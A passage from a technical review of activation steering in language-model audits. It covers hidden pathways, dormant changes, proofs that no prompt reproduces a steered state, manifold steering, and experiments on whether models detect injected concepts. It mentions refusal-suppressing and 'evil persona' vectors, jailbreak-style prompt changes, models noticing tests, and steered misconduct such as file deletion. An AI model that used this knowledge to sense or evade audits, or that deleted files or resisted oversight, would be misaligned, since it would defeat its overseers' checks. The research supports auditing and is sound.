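ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to 0. The network adds the three units and chooses class A if the sum is positive and class B otherwise. Natural activations come in only four forms, two for each class. The mean for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The steering vector from B to A is the class A mean minus the class B mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

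| Activation | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

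The patch turns both class-B cases into class A, so an experimenter who looks only at the answers sees a perfect result. In case 2, the change runs through unit 1, which the network also uses for one natural form of class A. In case 1, it runs entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Unit 3 is the hidden pathway in this network, but in a larger one it could also be a direction or a whole circuit.

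The problem comes from averaging. Half of class B has *h*₄ = 1 and the other half has *h*₄ = 0, so the steering vector lowers *h*₄ by 0.5. Adding the vector to an activation that already has *h*₄ = 0 changes *h*₄ to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally. Unit 3 subtracts *h*₄, so the negative value switches it on.

One possible check is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations and run the network again. In case 1, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are silent, and the answer goes back to B. Grant and colleagues take this reversal as confirmation that the original change depended on the unnatural part of the activation. But the check also reverses the change in case 2, which used no hidden pathway, because the patched activation there has the same nearest mixture. That mixture is the mean of class A, and the network does not assign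 even this mean to class A. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the individual units, which distinguish the two cases here.

Even that would not always help, because a misleading patch doesn't need a silent unit. In another example, the network computes

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

and its decision depends on the sign of *y*. On natural inputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ matter. Patching *h*₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes *y* from 1 to −1. The experimenter could conclude that *h*₂ normally carries the decision, although it never affects a natural one. All the coordinates involved take values that occur naturally, and only their combination is new. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example shows why a search for newly active units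 can miss the problem.

### Changes that appear only in some contexts

An intervention can also leave something behind in the network that has no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. They demonstrate it by giving the small network a third class, C, and a number *c* that represents the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score:

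- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = unit 3 + *c* − 1

In the patched case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. A and B both score 0.25, a tie that Grant and colleagues count as A, and C scores *c* − 0.5. As long as *c* is below 0.75, the network answers A and the patch seems to do exactly what the experimenter intended. Above 0.75, the network answers C.

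No natural activation leads to C at that level. Without the patch, the score for C is *c* − 1, so C can win only when *c* exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this limit at 1, but their matrices imply 1.25.) When *c* is between 0.75 and 1.25, only the intervention can produce the answer C. An experimenter who tested the patch only at *c* = 0 would see no sign of this effect.

This matters for audits that steer a model and then put it into an unusual situation. Even if a steering vector leaves the model's answers to ordinary questions unchanged, it may still interact with something specific to the test scenario, so an auditor can't conclude from that check that misconduct in the scenario reveals the model's character. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any units that become active only under the intervention, repeating the experiment with activations closer to the natural ones, and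 varying parts of the context that should not matter, though they acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Instead of checking an intervention afterwards, an experimenter can try to make it realistic from the start. The *counterfactual latent loss*, which Grant introduced in earlier work, adds a second goal to the training of DAS. For each swap, the experimenter works out which values the altered activation should represent and collects natural activations that represent the same values. Their average serves as a target. If *ẑ* is the relevant part of the altered activation and *z* is the same part of the target, the loss is

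½‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² − ½cos(*ẑ*, *z*)

This loss is small when the two vectors are close and point in the same direction. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the original loss, which rewards correct answers.

Grant and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten classes, each determined by two features. The first feature was near −1 or 1, and the second was near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each activation also contained many noise features. If the experimenter moves a second-feature value of 3 into an activation whose first feature is −1, the target is the average of all natural activations with those two values.

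The new loss brought the altered activations much closer to the natural ones, though the figures differ between versions of the paper. In one, the earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.043 to 0.024, while the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. In another, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 at equal accuracy. The loss also reduced the distance in Alpaca without lowering accuracy. Prices vary continuously, so the existing data contained few natural activations with the right values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable prompt for each swap.

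Interventions that kept activations closer to natural ones were also more reliable on new classes. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, the distance explained much of the variation in accuracy on a group of classes held out of training (*R*² = 0.73). Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance. The relationship is strong, but it comes from a very small classifier, and the errors around the fitted line are extremely uneven, so a few unusual runs may have influenced it heavily.

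*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes another approach to the same goal, moving activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie. Even if an activation lies near natural ones, there may be no prompt that produces it exactly.

The counterfactual latent loss requires examples of the state that the experimenter wants to create. These are easy to get for prices, where a suitable prompt is always available, but much harder to get when an auditor wants to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The ideal target would be a natural activation from the same scenario in a model without that suspicion, but an auditor who could obtain one would have little need for steering.

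### Can distance reveal a hidden pathway?

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell pernicious divergences from harmless ones. Their loss reduces both kinds, and a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. In the small network, for example, the input to unit 3 is exactly 0 on natural class-A activations, so raising *h*₁ by 0.01 switches the unit on. The unit's effect is tiny here, but in a network that gave it a large weight, the same small change could alter the decision.

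Grant and colleagues offer an approximate test for whether a departure from natural activations is harmless. The experimenter finds the natural activations nearest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off that surface. The experimenter then adds this part to many other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, the test classifies the departure as harmless. Grant and colleagues warn that the test can fail, especially for dormant changes, which appear only in contexts the experimenter may not have included.

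The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates a cruder rule. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean, √((*a* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − μ)), exceeds 2. It then labels the departure pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect of the original difference between the two runs. The effect-size criterion is hard to defend as a test of mechanism, since a patch that works as intended should also have a large effect. The distance threshold is also very low for long vectors. If natural activations are Gaussian with *d* independent dimensions, their typical distance is about √*d*, which is 10 when *d* is 100.

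The best evidence on such tests comes from Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They used versions of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B that contained known hidden pathways. These pathways stayed inactive on all the natural prompts in the experiment, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. The models chose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen tested whether a detector could tell which of the interventions that produced the intended answer had worked through a hidden pathway.

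They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen misleading success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the task with "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local flat surface scored only 0.21 to 0.46 in all four models, and neither exceeded 0.62 in any test. The misleading successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking shift in activations can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger shift. The test that Grant and colleagues proposed gave inconsistent scores, from 0.23 to 0.87.

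A test on later layers did better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later unit in natural runs that gave the same answer, forced the units back into these ranges during the intervention, and measured how much the model's preference for the answer fell. A large drop means the decision depended on unnatural activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their natural range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that compares combinations of units raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but it scored 0.48 for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing.

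Liu and Chen also found that DAS often learned to use the hidden pathways. In the same task, when the pathways visibly affected individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on them. This is expected, since DAS is rewarded only for the right answer. In GPT-2 small, an extra penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. Experimenters who train an intervention should therefore look beyond the layer where they intervene.

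These pathways were artificial, so the results don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen also looked for them in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on units outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, under a version of DAS that had to avoid both the direction that ordinary DAS found and the main direction of natural variation. With "is" and "are", 49 of its 154 successes showed this dependence. Liu and Chen treat these as possible hidden pathways, not confirmed ones, partly because later layers may react to the forced values and exaggerate the effect.

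The low rates are reassuring for simple patches and differences in means, at least on these grammatical tasks in models of up to seven billion parameters. But they cover only one kind of hidden pathway. In the models with known pathways, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when individual units left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unusual.

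## A proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state, and what it leaves open

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that practically no steered activation has a prompt that produces it. They conclude that steering a model into bad behaviour is not evidence that a user could get the same behaviour by typing. The proof alone doesn't show that an audit of a steered model describes a state that never occurs, because it rules out only exact matches and doesn't address how close a prompt can get to the steered activation.

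### Why almost every activation belongs to no prompt

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all prompts fit into one endless list, with the one-token prompts first, then the two-token prompts, and so on. A set that can be listed this way is called *countable*. Activations are vectors of real numbers, which cannot all be listed. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation at its last token, so prompts can produce only a countable set of activations. This set has zero volume in the continuous activation space, and a point drawn at random from a smooth distribution misses it with probability 1. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not *surjective*, meaning that some points in the activation space, in this case almost all of them, are not produced by any prompt.

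Mishra and colleagues build on a 2025 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that transformers are almost surely *injective*, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a function *d*(Θ) of the network's weights Θ. If every component of the network is *real-analytic*, meaning that a Taylor series describes it exactly around each point, then *d* is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, if one activation were *w* and the other *w*², they would be equal only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, and a randomly drawn weight almost never takes either value. So if even one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, random weights almost surely do too.

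Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that a finite number of ordinary training steps preserves injectivity. The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not those with ReLU, which has a kink at 0.

### Three kinds of steering vector

To apply this argument to steering, Mishra and colleagues replace *d* with

*g*(Θ) = ‖*h*₂ − (*h*₁ + *v*)‖²

where *h*₁ is the activation that the experimenter steers and *h*₂ is the natural activation of any candidate prompt. The candidate reproduces the steered state only if *g* is zero.

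In the simplest result, the vector *v* is drawn at random. The steered state then matches one produced by a prompt only if *v* equals *h*₂ − *h*₁ exactly for one of countably many pairs of prompts, which has probability zero.

Auditors don't use random vectors, though. A difference in means depends on the same weights as the activations, so it isn't an independent draw. But because *v* is computed from activations, *g* is still real-analytic, and finding one set of weights with *g* > 0 is enough to prove that *g* is nonzero for almost all weights. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for every case. For example, if *h*₁ and *h*₂ come from different token positions, they set everything to zero except the vectors that encode position, so that an activation depends only on its token's position.

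This construction assumes that the prompts used to compute the steering vector vary in length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the second assumption fails for chat models, whose prompts all begin and end with the same formatting tokens. This is probably harmless, because the effects of tokens that both sets share tend to cancel when the experimenter subtracts one mean from the other.

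The third result concerns a vector that the experimenter chooses to force a match. This is easy at one token, because the experimenter can pick any natural activation *h*₂ and set *v* = *h*₂ − *h*₁. But the same vector also has to produce a match at the next token, where both runs have new activations. If activations were single numbers, the steered run might have 3 and then 4 before the addition, and the natural run 5 and then 9. Adding 2 turns 3 into 5, which matches, but turns 4 into 6 instead of 9. Mishra and colleagues proved that a forced match almost surely breaks at the next token. An experimenter who copies the whole residual stream from another prompt's run in effect uses a different vector at each token, so this result doesn't apply to that kind of patching.

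The proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, which can matter for long prompts. A vector with 2,048 entries, the size in Llama 3.2 1B, can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different values if the computer stores each entry in 16 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens. Prompts of this length therefore outnumber the possible activations, so some must share one. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding. In their experiments, a version of Llama compressed to 4-bit numbers gave similar results to the original.

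### Searching for a matching prompt

Nobody can try every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues ran several limited searches on three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One steering vector suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and another gave the model an "evil" persona. They tested each vector on ten prompts.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and does the same at the next position. Mishra and colleagues counted a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the runner-up's. On natural activations, SipIt recovered the original prompts in all three models, with distances close to zero. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

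They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got only a few tokens wrong. The reconstructed prompts produced ordinary, unsteered answers. Steering at one layer moves each activation there by exactly |α|‖*v*‖, so some distance from the original was inevitable. It is more informative that the move rarely brought an activation closer to another token's than to the original token's, even at high steering strengths.

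SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples in front of a harmful request, each pairing another harmful request with a steered model's answer. They compared the resulting natural activations with steered ones on the same text. In Llama, 32 or 64 examples often overcame the model's refusals, but the distance from the steered activations was smallest with no examples and grew as more were added. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly. The examples therefore pushed behaviour in the same direction as steering, but through different activations.

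When told to, Llama could copy a steered answer word for word without matching the activations behind it. Similar behaviour, or even identical text, is therefore poor evidence that a prompt and a steering vector have put a model into the same state.

### Missing every prompt and still lying close

A steered activation that no prompt reproduces exactly can still be so close to one a prompt produces that later layers respond in practically the same way. The theorems hold for any non-zero steering vector, including one multiplied by a billionth. At that strength, the steered model would almost certainly write the same text as the unsteered one.

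When a computer processes several prompts in a batch, small numerical differences enter the activations, so even a natural activation can fail a test of exact equality. Mishra and colleagues therefore couldn't require a distance of exactly zero.

The SNR, which determines how well the statistician can recognise steering, grows in proportion to α, but the probability of an exact match is zero at every strength except α = 0. An auditor therefore can't use the proof to tell how strong steering must be before it becomes recognisable. The measured distances are more useful, but they should be compared with the distance between natural activations on similar texts, which Grant and colleagues used as their baseline. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

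The theorems also leave open whether a prompt could produce the same behaviour, since many different activations lead to the same next token. A caption in the paper nevertheless claims that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". In one of the paper's experiments, a simple change to the text raised the share of 572 harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered without a stock refusal phrase from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. On a version of the model with extra adversarial training, the share was 0% with the same text change and 91% with steering. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have judged the two models about equally unsafe, although the text change worked on only one of them. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately.

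### What later layers do with the difference

A departure from natural activations matters less if later layers remove it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin so that all its points had the same length, and passed the points through one or more layers. Neighbouring points ended up much further apart in some parts of the circle than in others. Natural activations lay where the layers stretched the space least, with strongly stretched regions between them. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-stretch regions *basins*. A small change to an activation within a basin has relatively little effect on later layers.

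They also created artificial activations. The hardest to distinguish from natural ones came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. The statistician's formula uses only these two quantities, so these activations would not score as unusual. But natural activations usually became somewhat longer as they passed through a layer, while the artificial ones often became shorter. At the best layer of each model, this change in length separated the two kinds with a score of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo, where guessing gives 0.5. At the last layers of Llama and Qwen, it was hardly better than guessing.

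As the artificial activations passed through more layers, the changes in their length came to resemble the natural pattern, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual error correction. Such correction could affect an audit in two opposite ways. It could return a steered activation to a state the model can reach without steering, which would make the original departure harmless. But correcting an activation also means processing it differently from a natural one, and that difference could leave a trace that later layers pick up. The classifier results don't settle which of these happens, because Finlayson and colleagues tested the classifier on artificial activations, not steered ones. They also computed the change in length from outside the network, and nothing shows that the network itself uses it.

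Their steering experiments suggest that effective steering moves an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from compliant answers fell into one basin and activations from refusals fell into another. When the researchers steered only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. Activations at later, unsteered tokens also tended to fall into the refusal basin, so most of this refusal came from the model's ordinary processing.

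If this account is right, a fixed steering strength will overshoot the basin for some activations and fall short for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On held-out web text, the model's top choice was Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, versus 74.8% with the best fixed strength. The gain is small but consistent with their explanation.

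### Capability falls as steering strength grows

Later layers may correct some effects of steering, but they don't prevent damage from strong steering. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) measures the intended effect and the damage separately. For each question, it uses two answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review, and measures the probability the model assigns to each. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's *preference*, and their sum gives its *utility*, a stand-in for its ability to produce a sensible answer of either kind. If steering changes the probabilities from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1, but utility falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

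In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the logarithm of the preference ratio at first changed almost linearly with α and then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain both curves by *validity decay*: the farther steering pushes an activation from the natural region, the less reliably later layers can process it. For positive α, they describe validity by

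*D*(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)²/*L*)^(−*p*)

where α₊ is the strength at which the steered activation crosses the natural region, and *L* and *p* determine how quickly validity falls beyond it. Negative α has its own three constants. The two curves are then

- preference log-odds = (*a*α + *b*)*D*(α) + *c*
- utility log-odds = *kD*(α) + *m*

Steering in the direction of the concept adds to preference through *a*α, but affects utility only through the loss of validity.

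These formulas fit the measurements well, with *R*² above 0.95 in most settings. However, a smooth curve is easy to fit with eight or nine adjustable constants. Xu and colleagues also assume that the activations leave the natural region, and don't measure whether they do. The same pattern appeared when they scaled up changes to the model's weights, so it isn't specific to steering vectors. Their measure of utility counts only the two prepared answers, so a model that switches to a different but equally sensible answer appears to have lost capability.

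The decline in utility still matters in practice. If a model misbehaves only at steering strengths where it also fails ordinary tasks, damage could plausibly explain the misconduct, as Anthropic acknowledged in the file-deletion case. An auditor can check for this by giving the steered model unrelated tasks at the same strength.

### Steering along a curve of natural activations

Steering in a straight line can move activations out of the natural region just because that region is curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* shows this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers recorded activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers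 fitted a smooth curve through them. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the loop, where natural activations are rare. *Manifold steering* instead follows the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday.

The researchers built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a probability distribution over the seven days, plus one category for all other words. A natural output puts most of its probability on one day and some on the neighbouring days, so these distributions also form a loop. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations.

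To measure how natural an output *p* is, they calculated its Bhattacharyya distance from a natural output *q*,

−log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*)

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Suppose *q* gives Thursday 0.8 and Wednesday and Friday 0.1 each. An output with 0.6 on Thursday, 0.3 on Wednesday and 0.1 on Friday is only about 0.03 away from it. An output that splits evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.46 away.

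For each pair of days, the researchers set the model's activation to each of 50 points along the path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They measured the distance from each output to the nearest point on the output curve, and they call the sum of these distances the path's *energy*. Lower energy means more natural outputs. They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

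| Task | Energy along the straight line | Energy along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between distant days. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the paths they found followed the activation curve much more closely than a straight line did (*R*² of 0.77 against 0.42).

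Steering in a straight line can also change something the experimenter meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict further numbers with the same mean and spread. They then steered it in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700. When the mean of its predictions reached 500, their spread was much larger than in the original lists. Steering along the curve of natural activations largely preserved the spread. In an audit, the auditor could mistake a side effect like this for an effect of the concept they changed.

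The non-surjectivity result also applies to manifold steering. A curve has uncountably many points but there are only countably many prompts, so almost none of the points are activations that a prompt produces. The advantage of manifold steering is that it keeps activations close to natural ones. The evidence for this is partly indirect, because the energy measures outputs, and an intervention can produce a natural output through a hidden pathway, as in the small two-class network.

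The method also requires a concept with a known structure. Weekdays have a fixed order, and the model states the answer in one word. The researchers say they have not yet tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, whose geometry may be harder to find.

### Learning the geometry without labels

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed the need to label each prompt with its answer and to specify the order of the answers. The experimenter still has to list the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week. They trained a small encoder network to map activations to points that lie far apart when the model's outputs differ greatly. The steering path is the shortest path between two activations, as measured by the encoder's distances. For the days of the week, a much slower calculation that used the model itself instead of the encoder gave almost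 exactly the same paths.

Oozeer and colleagues compared the three kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Lower energy again means more natural outputs.

| Task | Possible answers | Straight line | Curve from labels | Learned geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

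The learned geometry produced more natural outputs than the other two methods on the two tasks with few possible answers, but less natural ones on the letter and age tasks. It was also the only method that steered the model reliably. On the weekday task, the intended day was the top answer at the end of 76% of its paths, compared with 29% for the other two methods. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods scored better on letters and ages partly because they barely moved the model from its starting point.

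The curve from labels did no better than the straight line on weekdays, although it had cut the energy by almost two thirds in the original experiment. The absolute values also differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful. Even these are not entirely fair here, because the learned method replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other two replaced only a 64-dimensional part and kept the rest from the original prompt. Such a mixture may itself be unnatural, whatever path the replaced part follows.

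The encoder also learned from the model's outputs, and energy measures outputs. The low energy on weekdays therefore shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence that the activations along the path were natural.

None of these studies tested whether a model notices steering less when the activation follows a curve. The researchers didn't ask the models whether anything had changed, and they didn't search later layers for a signal of interference. A fair test would steer one model along a straight line and along a curve until both had the same effect on its behaviour, then compare the detection rates and false-positive rates. If the effects differed, a lower detection rate along the curve could just mean that the intervention had changed the model less.

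## Asking Claude and open-weight models whether a concept was injected

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models directly to test whether they notice steering. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025. In *concept injection*, the experimenter steers a model with a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asks whether it notices anything. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without steering, it never reported an injection. In later experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers reproduced part of this result but found simpler explanations for some of it.

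### Lindsey's experiment

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The main experiment used 50 randomly chosen words.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials but not others. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Steering began just before this question and continued throughout the answer.

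Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The 20% therefore leaves out trials in which the model noticed something but named the wrong concept, so it is not an ordinary detection rate. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate is probably below 3%.

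Success depended heavily on which layer Lindsey steered and how strongly. It peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors worked much less well, so the size of the disturbance is not all that matters. The model detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment, and then it detected only 9 out of 100.

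The model failed in several ways. At low strengths, it usually denied that a concept had been injected. Sometimes the injection obviously influenced the wording of its denial. When steered towards "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. Injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger steering produced garbled text.

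Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, often raised false alarms. So did models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. None of these pretrained models detected injections at a higher rate than it raised false alarms.

### Why the report has to come first

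In one trial, the model denied detecting an injected thought, began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Anyone reading that sentence could have worked out that something was wrong. If the model reports an injection before the concept appears in its answer, it can't have inferred the injection from the text, so the information must come from the activations.

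The form of the question also matters. If an experimenter steers a model towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may start with "I am thinking about", as it would without steering, and the steering then makes it add "love". The model can give this answer without recognizing anything unusual. A question about whether a thought was injected is harder to answer this way, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself lead the model to say "yes".

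The concept could still produce a "yes" without the model detecting it. A model with a strong tendency to talk about bread might claim to detect an injected thought because that answer lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could also talk about any concept. With this prompt, Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable rate for any newer Claude model. The closest later evidence is Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. Claude can report what these patterns represent when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report the rest of its processing. If only some injected concepts activate these patterns, that might explain why Claude notices some and misses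 others.

### Removing the vector before asking

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered, so it could have directly pushed the model towards particular words. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by using the *KV cache*, where a transformer stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use. The researchers steered layers 21 to 42 only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether a concept had been injected, and measured the probability that its next word was "yes".

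Any difference in the model's answer had to come from traces of the steering in the cache. The text was identical with and without steering, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own strange output, and the steering was no longer active when it answered.

With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explains how a transformer can access its earlier states and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

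Other prompts gave very different results, which makes a "yes" harder to interpret. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured each prompt's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates with and without an injection. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy was 70% with the explanatory document and 84% when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. The model's answers evidently reflected that something had changed, but not what kind of change it was.

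A vaguer prompt, which asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", gave 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text in place of the document. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this question correctly just because the concept is salient, without recognising that someone injected it.

The effect of the document also varied between models. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B had a balanced accuracy of 89%. Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy fell from 75% without the document to 38% with it, which means the model was about 24 percentage points less likely to answer "yes" when a concept had been injected than when none had. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of what a model can detect.

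A model's activations may also contain a signal of an injection even when its answer denies one. The researchers used the *logit lens*, which turns the activation at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word as if that layer were the last. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. For the four questions from the introduction, this means that later layers can carry the difference even though the model's answer does not report it.

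### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, the detection rate at the best layer was 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in unsteered trials, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

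The models correctly identified the concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should tend to resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in a likely word.

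On this account, a model that does name the right concept gets it from the steering itself, which makes the word more and more likely as the answer goes on. Three further experiments fit this explanation:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the injected word, for example "Bread." At layer 35 of Qwen, this raised correct identification from 6% to 24%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was only 11 percentage points, and there were still no false positives.
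- When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and 43 words when it was at layer 35.

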